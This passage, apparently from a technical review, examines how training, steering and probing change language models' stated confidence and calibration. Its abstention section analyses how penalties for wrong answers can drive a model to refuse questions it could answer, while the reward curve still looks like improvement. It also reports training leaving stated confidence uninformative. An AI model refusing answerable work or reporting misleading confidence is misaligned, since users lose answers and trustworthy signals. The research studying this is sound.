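Cacioli preregistered the first version of the experiment, and it failed. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, this version kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right. That removed nearly all the low-confidence examples. After training, the model gave almost every answer at least 95% confidence, and AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

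Cacioli then restored the other 893 questions, which was not in the registered plan. On 1,000 new trivia questions, AUROC rose to 0.774. The model now gave 5% confidence to 494 answers, of which 22.3% were right, and 95% to 498 answers, of which 77.1% were right. Its average confidence fell from at least 0.93 to 0.50, almost exactly its accuracy. The model had learned to separate answers that were likely to be right from those likely to be wrong, but ECE was still about 0.18 because its confidence levels were far too extreme.

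As a control, Cacioli trained another copy on the same questions and answers but shuffled the confidence targets among them. The mix of high and low targets stayed the same, so this copy could learn how often to say 5% but not when to say it. Its AUROC was 0.501, about chance. The real targets must therefore have taught the first copy something about which answers were likely to be right.

The control can't show that this was knowledge about the model itself. Questions that Gemma always gets wrong may be hard for most models, and shuffling also destroys information about general difficulty. Training a copy on another model's results, as Moon did for abstention, would test that explanation. Gemma's results within groups of similarly difficult questions give little reason to think it learned more than which questions are generally hard. AUROC fell by 0.233 among medium-difficulty questions,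 and its rise among hard ones could be due to chance.

The answers also changed, and accuracy fell by about 7.5 points in both versions, so training on wrong answers probably didn't cause the drop. The size of the AUROC gain is uncertain because the paper states a difference of 0.168, but its two scores differ by 0.220.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test the model hadn't trained on, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616 and accuracy from 54.2% to 77.4%. Training on trivia probably didn't teach the model that many new facts. The training also changed how the model wrote its answers, and Cacioli used different software to read them. The shuffled copy can't help explain the gains, because the software could read only 66 of its 498 replies.

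### Three ways to train Qwen3-4B

Fine-tuning, or further training on example answers, can bring a model's average confidence closer to its accuracy and improve how well its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 35,000 examples from seven tasks, including trivia, school mathematics and news classification. They measured token-probability confidence on classification tasks and P(True) on the others. Averaged over the tasks, AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879 and ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034. Average confidence, calculated from the paper's per-task results, fell from 0.93 to 0.81, while accuracy rose from 78.2% to 82.0%.

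Most of the fall in ECE didn't require the model to rank its answers better. On trivia questions, the researchers sorted the original model's answers into ten groups by confidence. Accuracy rose from each group to the next, from 16.5% in the lowest to 94.3% in the highest. In six of the groups, average confidence rounded to 1.000, but accuracy ranged from 45% to 94%. The model's confidence already ranked these answers well, but the differences were too small to show in three decimal places. Replacing each group's confidence with its actual accuracy would have removed almost all of the calibration error. Training also improved discrimination, raising AUROC on these questions from 0.829 to 0.908.

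This difference matters when the model uses its confidence to decide whether to look something up. With cutoffs from 0.1 to 0.9, the original model looked up between 25% and 31% of the questions, so moving the cutoff had little effect. After fine-tuning, the share ranged from under 2% to 84% over the same cutoffs. But when each version looked up about a fifth of the questions, lookups added 7.9 points of accuracy for the original model and 8.3 for the fine-tuned one. Much of the new control over how often the model looks things up came from spreading out its confidence values.

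Xie and colleagues also trained copies on the same data with reinforcement learning and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one reply over another. Their results don't fully support their conclusion that both methods made confidence less reliable. ECE fell to 0.135 with reinforcement learning and 0.117 with DPO, partly because accuracy rose. AUROC was almost unchanged at 0.809 with reinforcement learning and fell to 0.785 with DPO.

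The reinforcement learning also rewarded the model for judging its own answers correctly, which ordinary training for accuracy doesn't do. Because all three copies trained on the kinds of task used in the test, the results can't show whether the improvement from fine-tuning would carry over to new kinds of task.

### Rewarding calibration

Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, or RLCR, which Damani and colleagues proposed in 2025, adds a confidence penalty to the usual reward for a right answer. The model writes several responses to the same problem, each with its reasoning, an answer and a confidence p between 0 and 1. Software checks each answer and sets c to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is:

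R = c − (p − c)²

A right answer gets a reward of 0.99 if the model's confidence is 0.9, and 0.36 if it is 0.2. A wrong answer gets −0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 and −0.04 at 0.2. The training method subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then makes responses with a positive result more likely and the others less likely.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. If an answer has probability q of being right and the model states q as its confidence, the expected reward is q − q(1 − q), or q². This rises with q, so the model does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. Without the first part, which rewards correct answers, the expected reward would be −q(1 − q), which is zero when q is 0. The model could then get the best possible reward by giving an answer it was sure was wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

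*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) compared RLCR with other rewards by training a 7-billion-parameter and a 30-billion-parameter model on 30,000 mathematics problems. The table gives results on 1,000 other mathematics problems. The last column is the Brier score each model would get by always stating its average accuracy as its confidence.

| Model and reward | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Constant forecast |
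|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 0.208 | 0.644 | 0.208 | 0.182 |
| 7B, right answers only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.210 | 0.166 |
| 7B, RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.142 | 0.168 |
| 30B, before training | 0.137 | 0.609 | 0.144 | 0.187 |
| 30B, right answers only | 0.162 | 0.528 | 0.166 | 0.139 |
| 30B, RLCR | 0.029 | 0.807 | 0.110 | 0.144 |
| 30B, confidence stated before reasoning | 0.023 | 0.508 | 0.143 | 0.142 |

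RLCR improved discrimination in both models, and their Brier scores were clearly better than those of a constant forecast. These figures may be slightly too favourable, because the researchers used the same 1,000 problems to choose which stage of training to report.

In the last row, training changed little besides the model's average confidence. This model, which the paper calls CoCA-lite, had to state its confidence before it started reasoning. Its ECE was lower than with RLCR, but its Brier score was almost the same as a constant forecast's. Its results on other questions show this more clearly. It got 83% of the mathematics problems right, 62% of a set of trivia questions, 61% of a science test and 5% of a set of hard factual questions. Its ECE and Brier scores on all four are what a model would get by stating about 80% every time. It had learned how often it solved mathematics problems,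 and it stated nearly the same confidence on the hard factual questions, which it almost always got wrong.

The reward helps explain this. Finlay and colleagues trained this confidence to match the share of the model's responses to a problem that were right, so all responses to the same problem had the same target. Because training compares only responses to the same problem, it can reward a better confidence only if some of them state different numbers. If they all state 80%, none has an advantage. The researchers saw this kind of collapse when they trained the confidence stated before reasoning and the confidence stated after it together from the start. Their method, CALIBER, avoids this by training the earlier confidence alone first.

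CALIBER then trains the confidence stated after the answer to match whether that answer is right. On the mathematics problems, this later confidence had an AUROC of 0.806 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.797 in the 30-billion-parameter model. Another version, COREA-lite, also has the model state its confidence after answering, but trains it to match the model's overall success rate on the problem. Its AUROCs were almost as high, at 0.793 and 0.787, so most of CALIBER's performance may come from a sense of how hard the problem is for the model. The difference between CALIBER's confidence before and after answering measures how much the model learned from seeing its answer. On the non-mathematical questions, the 7-billion-parameter model raised its confidence by an average of 5 points when it was right and lowered it by 4 when it was wrong.

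RLCR also transferred to other kinds of question, though unevenly. In the 7-billion-parameter model, AUROC rose from 0.763 to 0.814 on trivia but only from 0.584 to 0.601 on the science test. On the hard factual questions, the model's average confidence fell from about 77% to about 60%, which was still far too high because it got only 5% of them right.

### Rewarding abstention

TruthRL includes abstention in its reward, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and -1 for a wrong answer. A model trained this way makes fewer errors, but it may have learned to answer more questions correctly rather than to decline the ones it would get wrong.

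Zhang and colleagues separate these effects by following what happens to each question. Let r₀ be the original error rate and c the share of questions the trained model answers. The error rate among its answers is:

r = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis

G_ans is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions the model still answers. G_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model got wrong.

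Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong before training. After training, it declines 40 questions, including 30 it would have got wrong, and makes 5 fewer errors on the other 60. That leaves 15 errors in 60 answers, an error rate of 25%. Abstention alone would have left 20 errors, a rate of 33%. Someone who looked only at the error rate would credit the whole drop from 50% to 25% to better abstention.

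The researchers compared models trained with TruthRL against the original models with a confidence cutoff, set so that both answered the same number of questions. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of the questions the TruthRL models declined were ones the original models had got wrong. The figure was 59.5% for a cutoff on average token probability and 84.6% for one on semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. The TruthRL models still made fewer errors than the originals with the semantic entropy cutoff because their answers had improved. They had learned to decline about as well as the original models could with that cutoff, although it requires several answers to each question.

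R-Tuning's error rate averaged 29.0%, compared with 23.6% for the semantic entropy cutoff on the original models at the same coverage.

Changing TruthRL's reward for abstention from −0.5 to 0.5 hardly changed how often the models declined to answer. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points. Terven and colleagues point out one reason this can happen. If every response in a group gives an answer, a higher penalty for answering lowers all their rewards equally, and subtracting the group average cancels it. When they trained Qwen3-14B with a penalty that depended on the requested threshold, the average score improved slightly, but one of the three training runs got worse, so the result is inconclusive.

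### How a model can learn to refuse everything

Penalties for wrong answers can also make a model decline questions it could answer well. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show mathematically how this can happen in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and declining earns 0. The model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 40% chance on the rest. Answering earns an average of 0.6 points on the easier questions and loses 1.4 on the harder ones, so the model should answer only the easier half. But answering everything loses an average of 0.4 points per question, which is worse than declining everything.

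If the model's tendency to answer depends on parameters that all questions share, training lowers that tendency for every question, because answering loses points overall. The model then declines easy questions along with hard ones. If each question had its own parameters, training would move towards the right decision for each.

A model that has gone too far then struggles to recover. Let σ(v) be its probability of answering, where v is a number that training adjusts. The reward changes v in proportion to:

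σ(v) · (1 − σ(v))

This factor is 0.11 when the model answers 88% of the time, 0.01 when it answers 1%, and 0.001 when it answers 0.1%. Developers usually add a penalty that should pull the model back if it moves too far from the original, but that pull includes the same factor, so it weakens too. The average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so a developer watching only the reward would see steady improvement.

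A common form of reinforcement learning can make this worse because it divides the differences in reward within a group of responses by their standard deviation, which can cancel out the size of the penalty. When only one response in a group of G gives an answer and the others abstain, the adjusted reward is √(G − 1) if the answer is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point or 4.5. A penalty of 4.5 should make the model answer only when its confidence is above 82%, but here the training favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%.

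Che and colleagues report that, within ten training steps, real language models stopped answering questions they could still solve. Their main tests used a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model eventually started answering again, as the theory predicts. The mathematical results for whole responses don't cover an ordinary language model, which uses the same parameters to write answers and refusals. Not every abstention reward leads to total refusal, since the TruthRL models still answered between 19% and 92% of the questions.

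The proposed solution is to have the model always answer and state its confidence during training, reward both accuracy and a good Brier score, and apply the confidence cutoff only when the model is in use. This is close to RLCR. It avoids the trap because the Brier score pushes a confidence of zero upward with strength 2q, where q is the probability that the answer is right, so the push stays strong whenever the answer has a reasonable chance of being right.

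### What training for accuracy does to confidence

Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers can instead raise a model's stated confidence. In the experiments by Finlay and colleagues, it left both models stating close to 100% for nearly everything, with AUROCs of 0.502 and 0.528. This reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so it does nothing to preserve whatever information the number carried.

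Training can change token probabilities differently. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, used different methods to train copies of Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics problems. They measured how concentrated each copy's next-token probabilities were before it started reasoning, and whether this predicted which problems it would solve. Averaged over four test sets, AUROC was 0.594 for the original model and 0.320 after reinforcement learning for accuracy. A score that far below 0.50 still contains information, because reversing the ranking would give 0.680, but only someone with graded answers would know to reverse it.

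The same copy's token probabilities after the reasoning were useful without being reversed. The researchers had the model solve each problem many times and took the most common answer, which was right 57.4% of the time. Keeping only the most confident tenth of the solutions, judged by these probabilities, raised accuracy to 62.8%. Training for accuracy can therefore make a model's stated confidence useless without removing all the information from its probabilities.

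The ordinary training that turns a base model into a chat model also raises confidence. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their chat versions on 22,267 factual questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose in every pair, from 0.017–0.097 in the base models to 0.262–0.400 in the chat versions. The chat versions also gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95.

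A count of errors above a fixed cutoff can't show whether the ranking got worse, because a uniform rise in confidence also pushes more errors above it. The number of right answers above the cutoff rose too. For Mistral-7B, right answers above the cutoff rose from 2,378 to 4,133, while errors rose from 97 to 1,366.

Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy's AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in chat models, where 0.5 is chance. This can't be true of chat models in general. Zhang and colleagues used semantic entropy on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the same chat models, with questions from one of the same sets. Lowering coverage, the share of questions answered, from 92% to 74% cut the error rate from 14.6% to 7.1%. A signal with almost no information would have left the error rate nearly unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' prompts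 asked for step-by-step reasoning, which may explain part of the disagreement.

The prompt format also accounts for more of the confident errors than Huang and colleagues suggest. They tested three chat models without the usual markers for where the user's message and the reply begin. Llama-3-8B's confident errors fell from 637 to 108, compared with 18 for its base model. Most of the increase over the base model also disappeared for Qwen3-8B, and about half for Mistral-7B. The remaining increase comes from changes in the parameters.

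Results from continued DPO training on Mistral-7B support this. Between the first and eighth passes through the data, confident errors rose from 1,630 to 2,409 and ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.391. DPO widens the gap Δ between the preferred and rejected replies. The slope of its loss is −β · σ(−β · Δ), where β is a positive constant. This slope never reaches zero, so widening the gap always lowers the loss, even when the model has no knowledge to support its preference. Limiting the gap reduced confident errors at the eighth pass to 1,559, although ECE still rose to 0.332.

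### The results at different sizes

The table compares the main results. Each cell gives the value before and after training, and a dash marks a figure the paper doesn't provide. Mean confidence is calculated from the papers' other results, and is sometimes only an upper or lower limit.

| Study, model and training | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | AUROC on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
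| Cacioli, Gemma 3 4B, filtered targets | ≥0.93 → ≥0.93 | ≥0.36 → ≥0.44 | 0.554 → 0.509 | 57.2% → 49.6% | – |
| Cacioli, Gemma 3 4B, all targets | ≥0.93 → 0.50 | ≥0.36 → 0.18 | 0.554 → 0.774 | 57.2% → 49.7% | 0.535 → 0.616 |
| Xie and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 0.93 → 0.81 | 0.163 → 0.034 | 0.806 → 0.879 | 78.2% → 82.0% | – |
| Xie and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 0.93 → 0.88 | 0.163 → 0.135 | 0.806 → 0.809 | 78.2% → 80.6% | – |
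| Finlay and colleagues, 7B, right answers only | 0.97 → 1.00 | 0.208 → 0.211 | 0.644 → 0.502 | 76.1% → 78.9% | 0.763 → 0.674 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 7B, RLCR | 0.97 → ≤0.88 | 0.208 → 0.092 | 0.644 → 0.753 | 76.1% → 78.6% | 0.763 → 0.814 |
| Terven and colleagues, Qwen3-14B, trained copy | – | – | 0.779 → 0.852 | answers fixed | 0.648 → 0.787 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30B, RLCR | – → 0.80–0.86 | 0.137 → 0.029 | 0.609 → 0.807 | 75.1% → 82.6% | 0.597 → 0.808 |
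| Finlay and colleagues, 30B, confidence before reasoning | – → 0.80 | 0.137 → 0.023 | 0.609 → 0.508 | 75.1% → 82.8% | 0.597 → 0.495 |

For the models that Finlay and colleagues trained, the last column refers to trivia questions.

Training can improve small models' discrimination, meaning how well their confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. AUROC, which measures this, rose in models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and in Qwen3-14B it rose on a fixed set of answers. A fall in average confidence doesn't show whether discrimination has improved. Average confidence fell both in Gemma, where discrimination improved a lot, and in Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning, where it barely improved.

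None of these studies can isolate the effect of size, because none trains several sizes of one model family identically and reports all these results. Finlay and colleagues come closest because they applied the same rewards to both their models. RLCR raised AUROC by 0.109 in the 7-billion-parameter model and by 0.198 in the 30-billion-parameter one, but the two have different architectures and started from different levels. In earlier experiments, Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, but gave only the smaller one preparatory training. They warn against attributing the difference to size.

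## What changes inside a model when its confidence falls?

When researchers change a model's confidence through prompts or training, they have to infer from its replies what changed inside it. If the model's parameters are public, they can also record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a question, and alter them to see how its confidence responds. A single adjustment that lowers confidence on every question would explain a uniform shift, but a gain in self-knowledge requires some internal difference between the questions the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

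### Activations, probes and steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers. The activations for each token are a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer adds its output to these numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

A linear probe is a simple predictor that researchers train on activations. Suppose they want to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. They record the activations h for many questions, grade the model's answers, and look for weights w and a constant b that make this sum match the grades as closely as possible:

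prediction = w · h + b

The expression w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. If we think of the activations as a point in space, the weights give a direction, and the prediction rises as the point moves in that direction. A probe has thousands of weights and can fit chance patterns in its training questions, so we judge it only by its results on new questions.

An accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) could predict both correctness and stated confidence from activations at several points in the text, but altering the activations at those points didn't change the confidence the model stated.

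Steering, as in the earlier experiments on caution, can test for such an effect. It adds a fixed vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations:

h → h + αv

To find v, researchers usually subtract the average activations in low-confidence cases from the average in high-confidence cases.

Adding one vector to every question is well suited to moving the general level of confidence. Suppose a model's confidence depends on some weighted sum of its activations, u · h. After steering, the sum is:

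u · (h + αv) = u · h + α(u · v)

The last term doesn't depend on the question, so every sum changes by the same amount. If the sums are log-odds, two questions with sums of 3 and 1 have confidences of 0.95 and 0.73. Subtracting 2 from both sums lowers the confidences to 0.73 and 0.27. Their order doesn't change, so AUROC stays the same.

A real model has more layers after the point where researchers add the vector, and those layers aren't linear. Some parts of them pass on positive numbers and block most negative ones. If sums of 3, 1 and 0.5 fall by 2 before reaching such a part, they become 1, 0 and 0, and the model no longer distinguishes the last two questions. Models also rescale activations by their overall size, so the same vector has more effect on a question whose activations are small. Steering can therefore merge or reorder confidence values, and researchers can tell whether it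 did only by comparing AUROC before and after.

Steering a model towards lower confidence in equal steps can reduce its stated confidence very unevenly. When Miao and Ungar (2026) did this with the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, its average stated confidence fell from 88% to 86%, then to 39%, and then to 11%.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

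Miao and Ungar studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In one prompt, they asked the model only for an answer. In another, they asked how confident it was that it could answer, and told it not to try. They trained a probe on activations from the first prompt, taken before the model had written anything, to predict how many of 50 attempts at the question would be right. They trained another on activations from the second prompt to predict stated confidence. On new questions, the probes for Qwen2.5-7B explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence.

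They then measured the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has well-calibrated information about its accuracy but fails to use it when stating its confidence.

The angle is weaker evidence for this than it seems. In a space with 3,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size, so a value under 0.04 means roughly that the directions are no more alike than chance. The two predictions can still be related. Suppose the accuracy and confidence predictions for four questions are both 1, 2, 3 and 4. The two axes are perpendicular on a graph, but the predictions rank the questions identically. To test whether stated confidence follows the accuracy signal, researchers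 have to correlate the two across questions.

The angle also depends on how they find the directions. When Miao and Ungar used differences between averages instead of probe weights, the cosine in the same model rose to 0.26 with the prompt that asked only for confidence, but fell to −0.63 with a prompt that asked for both confidence and an answer. They call this "reasoning contamination" because they think solving the problem disrupts the confidence signal. But the prompt they print asks for the confidence first, and they describe taking the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The reversal must therefore come from something else, such as the wording of the prompt.

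Their steering experiments are clearer. They asked for confidence on each question using 11 versions of the prompt, most of which included a note requesting a particular level of confidence. For each question, they subtracted the average activations of the low-confidence replies from those of the high-confidence replies, then averaged the differences across all questions. Anything that distinguishes hard questions from easy ones cancels out, so the resulting vector should affect only the general level of confidence.

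The vector moved average confidence up and down in all three models, and one made from mathematics problems also worked on other subjects. In Llama-3.1-8B, the mathematics vector changed average confidence on trivia questions from 24% to 6% in one direction and 77% in the other. Qwen2.5-7B hardly responded to it, with averages between 53% and 64% on the same questions. These averages show that a direction can control how much confidence a model states, but not whether the questions kept the same ranking by confidence.

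### What the probe contributed

Miao and Ungar next used the probe to choose a steering strength for each problem. The probe predicted how often the model would solve the problem, and they corrected that prediction with isotonic regression. They had already worked out the average confidence that each steering strength produced on other problems, so they picked the strength that should make the model state a confidence equal to the corrected prediction.

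The table shows the results on MATH, a set of competition problems. The researchers report that ECE fell four- to sevenfold, but the scores in their table show a 3.4- to 10.6-fold drop. The last column is calculated from those scores.

| Model | ECE | Brier | Largest fall in Brier from a constant subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 → 0.037 | 0.084 → 0.024 | 0.022 of 0.060 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 → 0.033 | 0.159 → 0.021 | 0.123 of 0.138 |
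| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 → 0.107 | 0.167 → 0.035 | 0.130 of 0.132 |

A Brier score is the square of the average gap between confidence and outcome, plus the variance of that gap. Subtracting the same amount from every confidence value can remove only the first part, which is never larger than the square of ECE. For Qwen2.5-7B, such a shift could therefore account for almost all of the improvement. For Llama, it could account for about a third at most, and the rest must have come from either a different spread of confidence values or information about individual questions. The results table doesn't include AUROC, which would help distinguish between these two explanations.

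Any new information about individual questions came from the probe. The researchers trained it on the model's activations and graded answers, corrected its output, and converted each prediction into a steering strength, so the probe determined which questions got lower confidence. A user could get much the same number without steering the model by printing the probe's corrected prediction beside the answer. The experiment shows that a small model's activations contain useful information about its accuracy, but not that the model will use this information when its general confidence falls.

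The probe may also have learned only which problems are generally hard, since competition problems range from easy to very difficult. The earlier test with pairs of models could check this.

### When a model forms its stated confidence

A model might estimate its confidence only when asked, or as soon as it has answered. Kumaran and colleagues tested this in Gemma 3 27B, mainly on trivia questions. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break, a request for confidence and a final colon. Activations at the line break can't reflect the request that follows, because they depend only on earlier text.

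Steering at the line break changed the confidence the model later stated, and worked best in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect. This suggests that the model forms a confidence signal right after its answer and uses it when asked how confident it is.

The researchers also took the line-break activations from a question with low stated confidence and put them into one with high stated confidence. The model's stated confidence on the second question fell, although the question's text and answer had not changed. Activations from another high-confidence question didn't have this effect. The line-break activations therefore hold something that varies from question to question, and this variation is necessary but not sufficient for self-knowledge.

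Other routes contribute too. When the researchers used a shorter prompt and stopped the final colon from drawing on the line break, about 21% of the stated scores changed, compared with about 10% when they blocked a neighbouring token instead.

Six measures based on token probabilities together accounted for only 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break accounted for 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this to mean that the activations contain a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But stated confidence was no better at finding errors than the average token probability of the answer, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

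### Correctness or readiness to commit?

The extra content may concern what the model is about to do. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), the model first answers a question and states its confidence. A separate prompt then shows it the answer and asks whether to give this to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran compares how well the same confidence score predicts the two outcomes:

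gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

Across eight models and four sets of questions, stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16. For token probabilities, the average gap was close to zero.

A gap like this can arise even if a model's confidence is a well-calibrated estimate of its accuracy. Suppose a model declines whenever its confidence is below 70%. Its confidence then predicts every decision, but it can't predict correctness perfectly, because some answers given at 80% are wrong. To allow for this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict, in the four models that answered without reasoning first. What remained helped predict whether the model would stand by its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but not whether the answer was right (0.49).

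This depends on token probabilities capturing most of the model's information about correctness. In these models, they predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. Another explanation for the remaining agreement is that the model reads its own answer in a new prompt both when it states its confidence and when it makes its decision, so any quirk in how it judges answers shown to it would affect both.

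Probes on Gemma 4 31B gave a similar result. After the model had answered, but before it saw the request to commit or decline, a probe predicted its later decision with an AUROC of 0.94. The best probe for correctness reached only about 0.66, and the two probe directions were nearly orthogonal (cosine −0.01). Unsurprisingly, activations predict a model's own behaviour better than they predict facts about the world, but this gap is large enough that a strong internal "confidence" signal could mostly reflect whether the model will commit to its answer.

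Kumaran's probe for correctness had an AUROC of 0.53, hardly better than chance, when it used activations from before the answer. Miao and Ungar's probe also used pre-answer activations and did much better. The two studies used different models, methods and questions. Kumaran's questions came from SimpleQA, where most questions are about obscure facts and few look easy. A probe has much more information to use when the difficulty is visible in the question, as it often is in mathematics.

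If these findings hold for small models, a prompt or training method could lower stated confidence by making a model less ready to commit, without changing its information about which answers are right. However, Kumaran's models are all well above the size limit for small models.

### Mechanisms that change confidence across questions

Some parts of a model adjust its token probabilities without changing which token is most probable. Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues described one such mechanism, "entropy neurons", in 2024. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi explain in *Calibration Across Layers* (2025) that these neurons sit in the final layers and write to a part of the activations that has almost no direct effect on the token scores.

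Entropy neurons influence confidence through the final rescaling step, in which the model divides its activations by their overall size before computing the token scores. An entropy neuron makes the activations larger in a way that favours no token, so all the scores are smaller after the division. This works much like raising the temperature. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens whose scores differ by 2, which gives the more probable one a probability of 0.88. If the neuron halves the scores, the difference becomes 1 and the probability falls to 0.73.

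An entropy neuron keeps the tokens in the same order for each question, but it may change how the questions rank by confidence. If the neuron is more active on some questions than on others, two answers that both had a probability of 0.88 can end up at 0.88 and 0.73. Entropy neurons could therefore shift confidence uniformly or carry information about particular questions, depending on when they are active. Finding that a neuron changes confidence but not accuracy doesn't show which of these it does.

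Joshi and colleagues looked for similar adjustments in earlier layers. They applied the model's final step to the activations after each layer to see what it would have answered at that point. In the small model Phi-2, accuracy on humanities questions was near chance until layer 22 and levelled off around layer 26. ECE rose between layers 25 and 28, then fell again by layer 31. The model's answers had largely settled by then, so the last layers mainly corrected its confidence in them.

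The researchers also found a direction in the activations that affects confidence. Small changes along it reduced ECE and the largest calibration gap in any group of answers, without lowering accuracy. A uniform shift in confidence can also reduce both measures, so these results don't show whether the direction helps to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### The overconfidence circuit

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced high stated confidence to a small set of components in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered questions and rated its answers from 0 to 99. The researchers then replaced each wrong answer with the right one, left the rest of the text unchanged, and measured the change in the model's preference for high numbers over low ones. They kept the cases in which this preference fell sharply and traced which connections inside the model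 accounted for the fall.

Removing the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers on two sets of factual questions. Most of the important components were in the middle and later layers, and they were largely the same across different sets of questions.

These components don't seem to detect whether an answer is true. In Qwen2.5-3B, replacing the model's wrong answer with the right one lowered the preference by 8.5 points, compared with 7.7 for a plausible wrong answer and 8.7 for an unrelated phrase. The model appears to favour whatever it said, which fits Kim and Kang's finding that models tend to prefer their own wrong answers.

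But Zhao and colleagues identified the overconfidence circuit using only cases where the right answer made the model less confident. When they repeated the search on cases where the right answer raised its confidence, the ten most important components were all different. A different part of the model may therefore respond to correctness, even if the overconfidence circuit doesn't.

The researchers then steered the top ten components, applying the same correction to every question. They did this only while the model was stating its confidence, so its answers stayed the same. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA. The last row shows what happened when they replaced the components' activations with an average instead of steering them.

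| Intervention | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Steering, strength 0.4 | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Steering, strength 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Steering, strength 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 |
| Average activations | 0.018 | 0.161 |

When steering strength rose from 0.5 to 0.6, ECE fell by two-thirds but the Brier score got worse. Because the answers were fixed, this suggests that the model's confidence became less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones. The scores at the strongest settings would fit a model that states almost the same confidence for every question. A model that gets 20% of questions right and always states 20% has a Brier score of 0.16, and Llama's scores before steering are consistent with an accuracy of about 20%. Choosing between the two strengths by ECE would favor 0.6, even though confidence at that setting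 appears to carry less information about which answers are right.

Zhao and colleagues report no AUROC, so this remains an inference. They compare their method with Platt scaling, which can't improve the ranking. In all four combinations of model and question set they tested, Platt scaling had a lower ECE (0.008 to 0.036) than the best steering strength (0.020 to 0.103). The calibration gains from steering therefore don't require new information about individual answers. They present steering as evidence about the circuit and don't claim that it is the better correction.

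### Signals tied to particular questions

A mechanism for self-knowledge has to respond differently to different questions. One candidate is a signal of whether the model recognises the person, place or thing a question is about. Zhao and colleagues cite *Do I Know This Entity?*, by Javier Ferrando and colleagues, for tracing a circuit for this kind of knowledge.

Such a signal could raise confidence on questions about familiar names and lower it on obscure ones, which would improve the ranking. But a model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about the person. Suppose it knows where a famous chemist was born but not who supervised her thesis. If the signal depends only on her name, it will be equally strong for both questions and can't identify the one the model will get wrong.

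Researchers could check whether the signal separates right answers from wrong ones among questions about the same person. How familiar a name is also indicates how hard a question is in general, so the earlier test with pairs of models applies here. The line-break activations in Gemma 3 27B may be more informative, because the model has already written its answer by then. But Kumaran's results suggest that these activations mostly reflect whether the model will commit to its answer.

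### Does confidence drive abstention?

Steering can also test whether changing an internal signal changes what a model does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, researchers gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice factual questions with a fifth option to decline. They found the steering vector by comparing 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer over declining with 25 on which it did so only weakly. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the vector couldn't simply represent the difference between right and wrong answers.

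On 500 other questions, abstention was 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. The published rates imply the following results per 100 questions:

| Steering | Answered | Right | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest towards low confidence | 33.5 | 19.8 | 13.7 | 59.2% |
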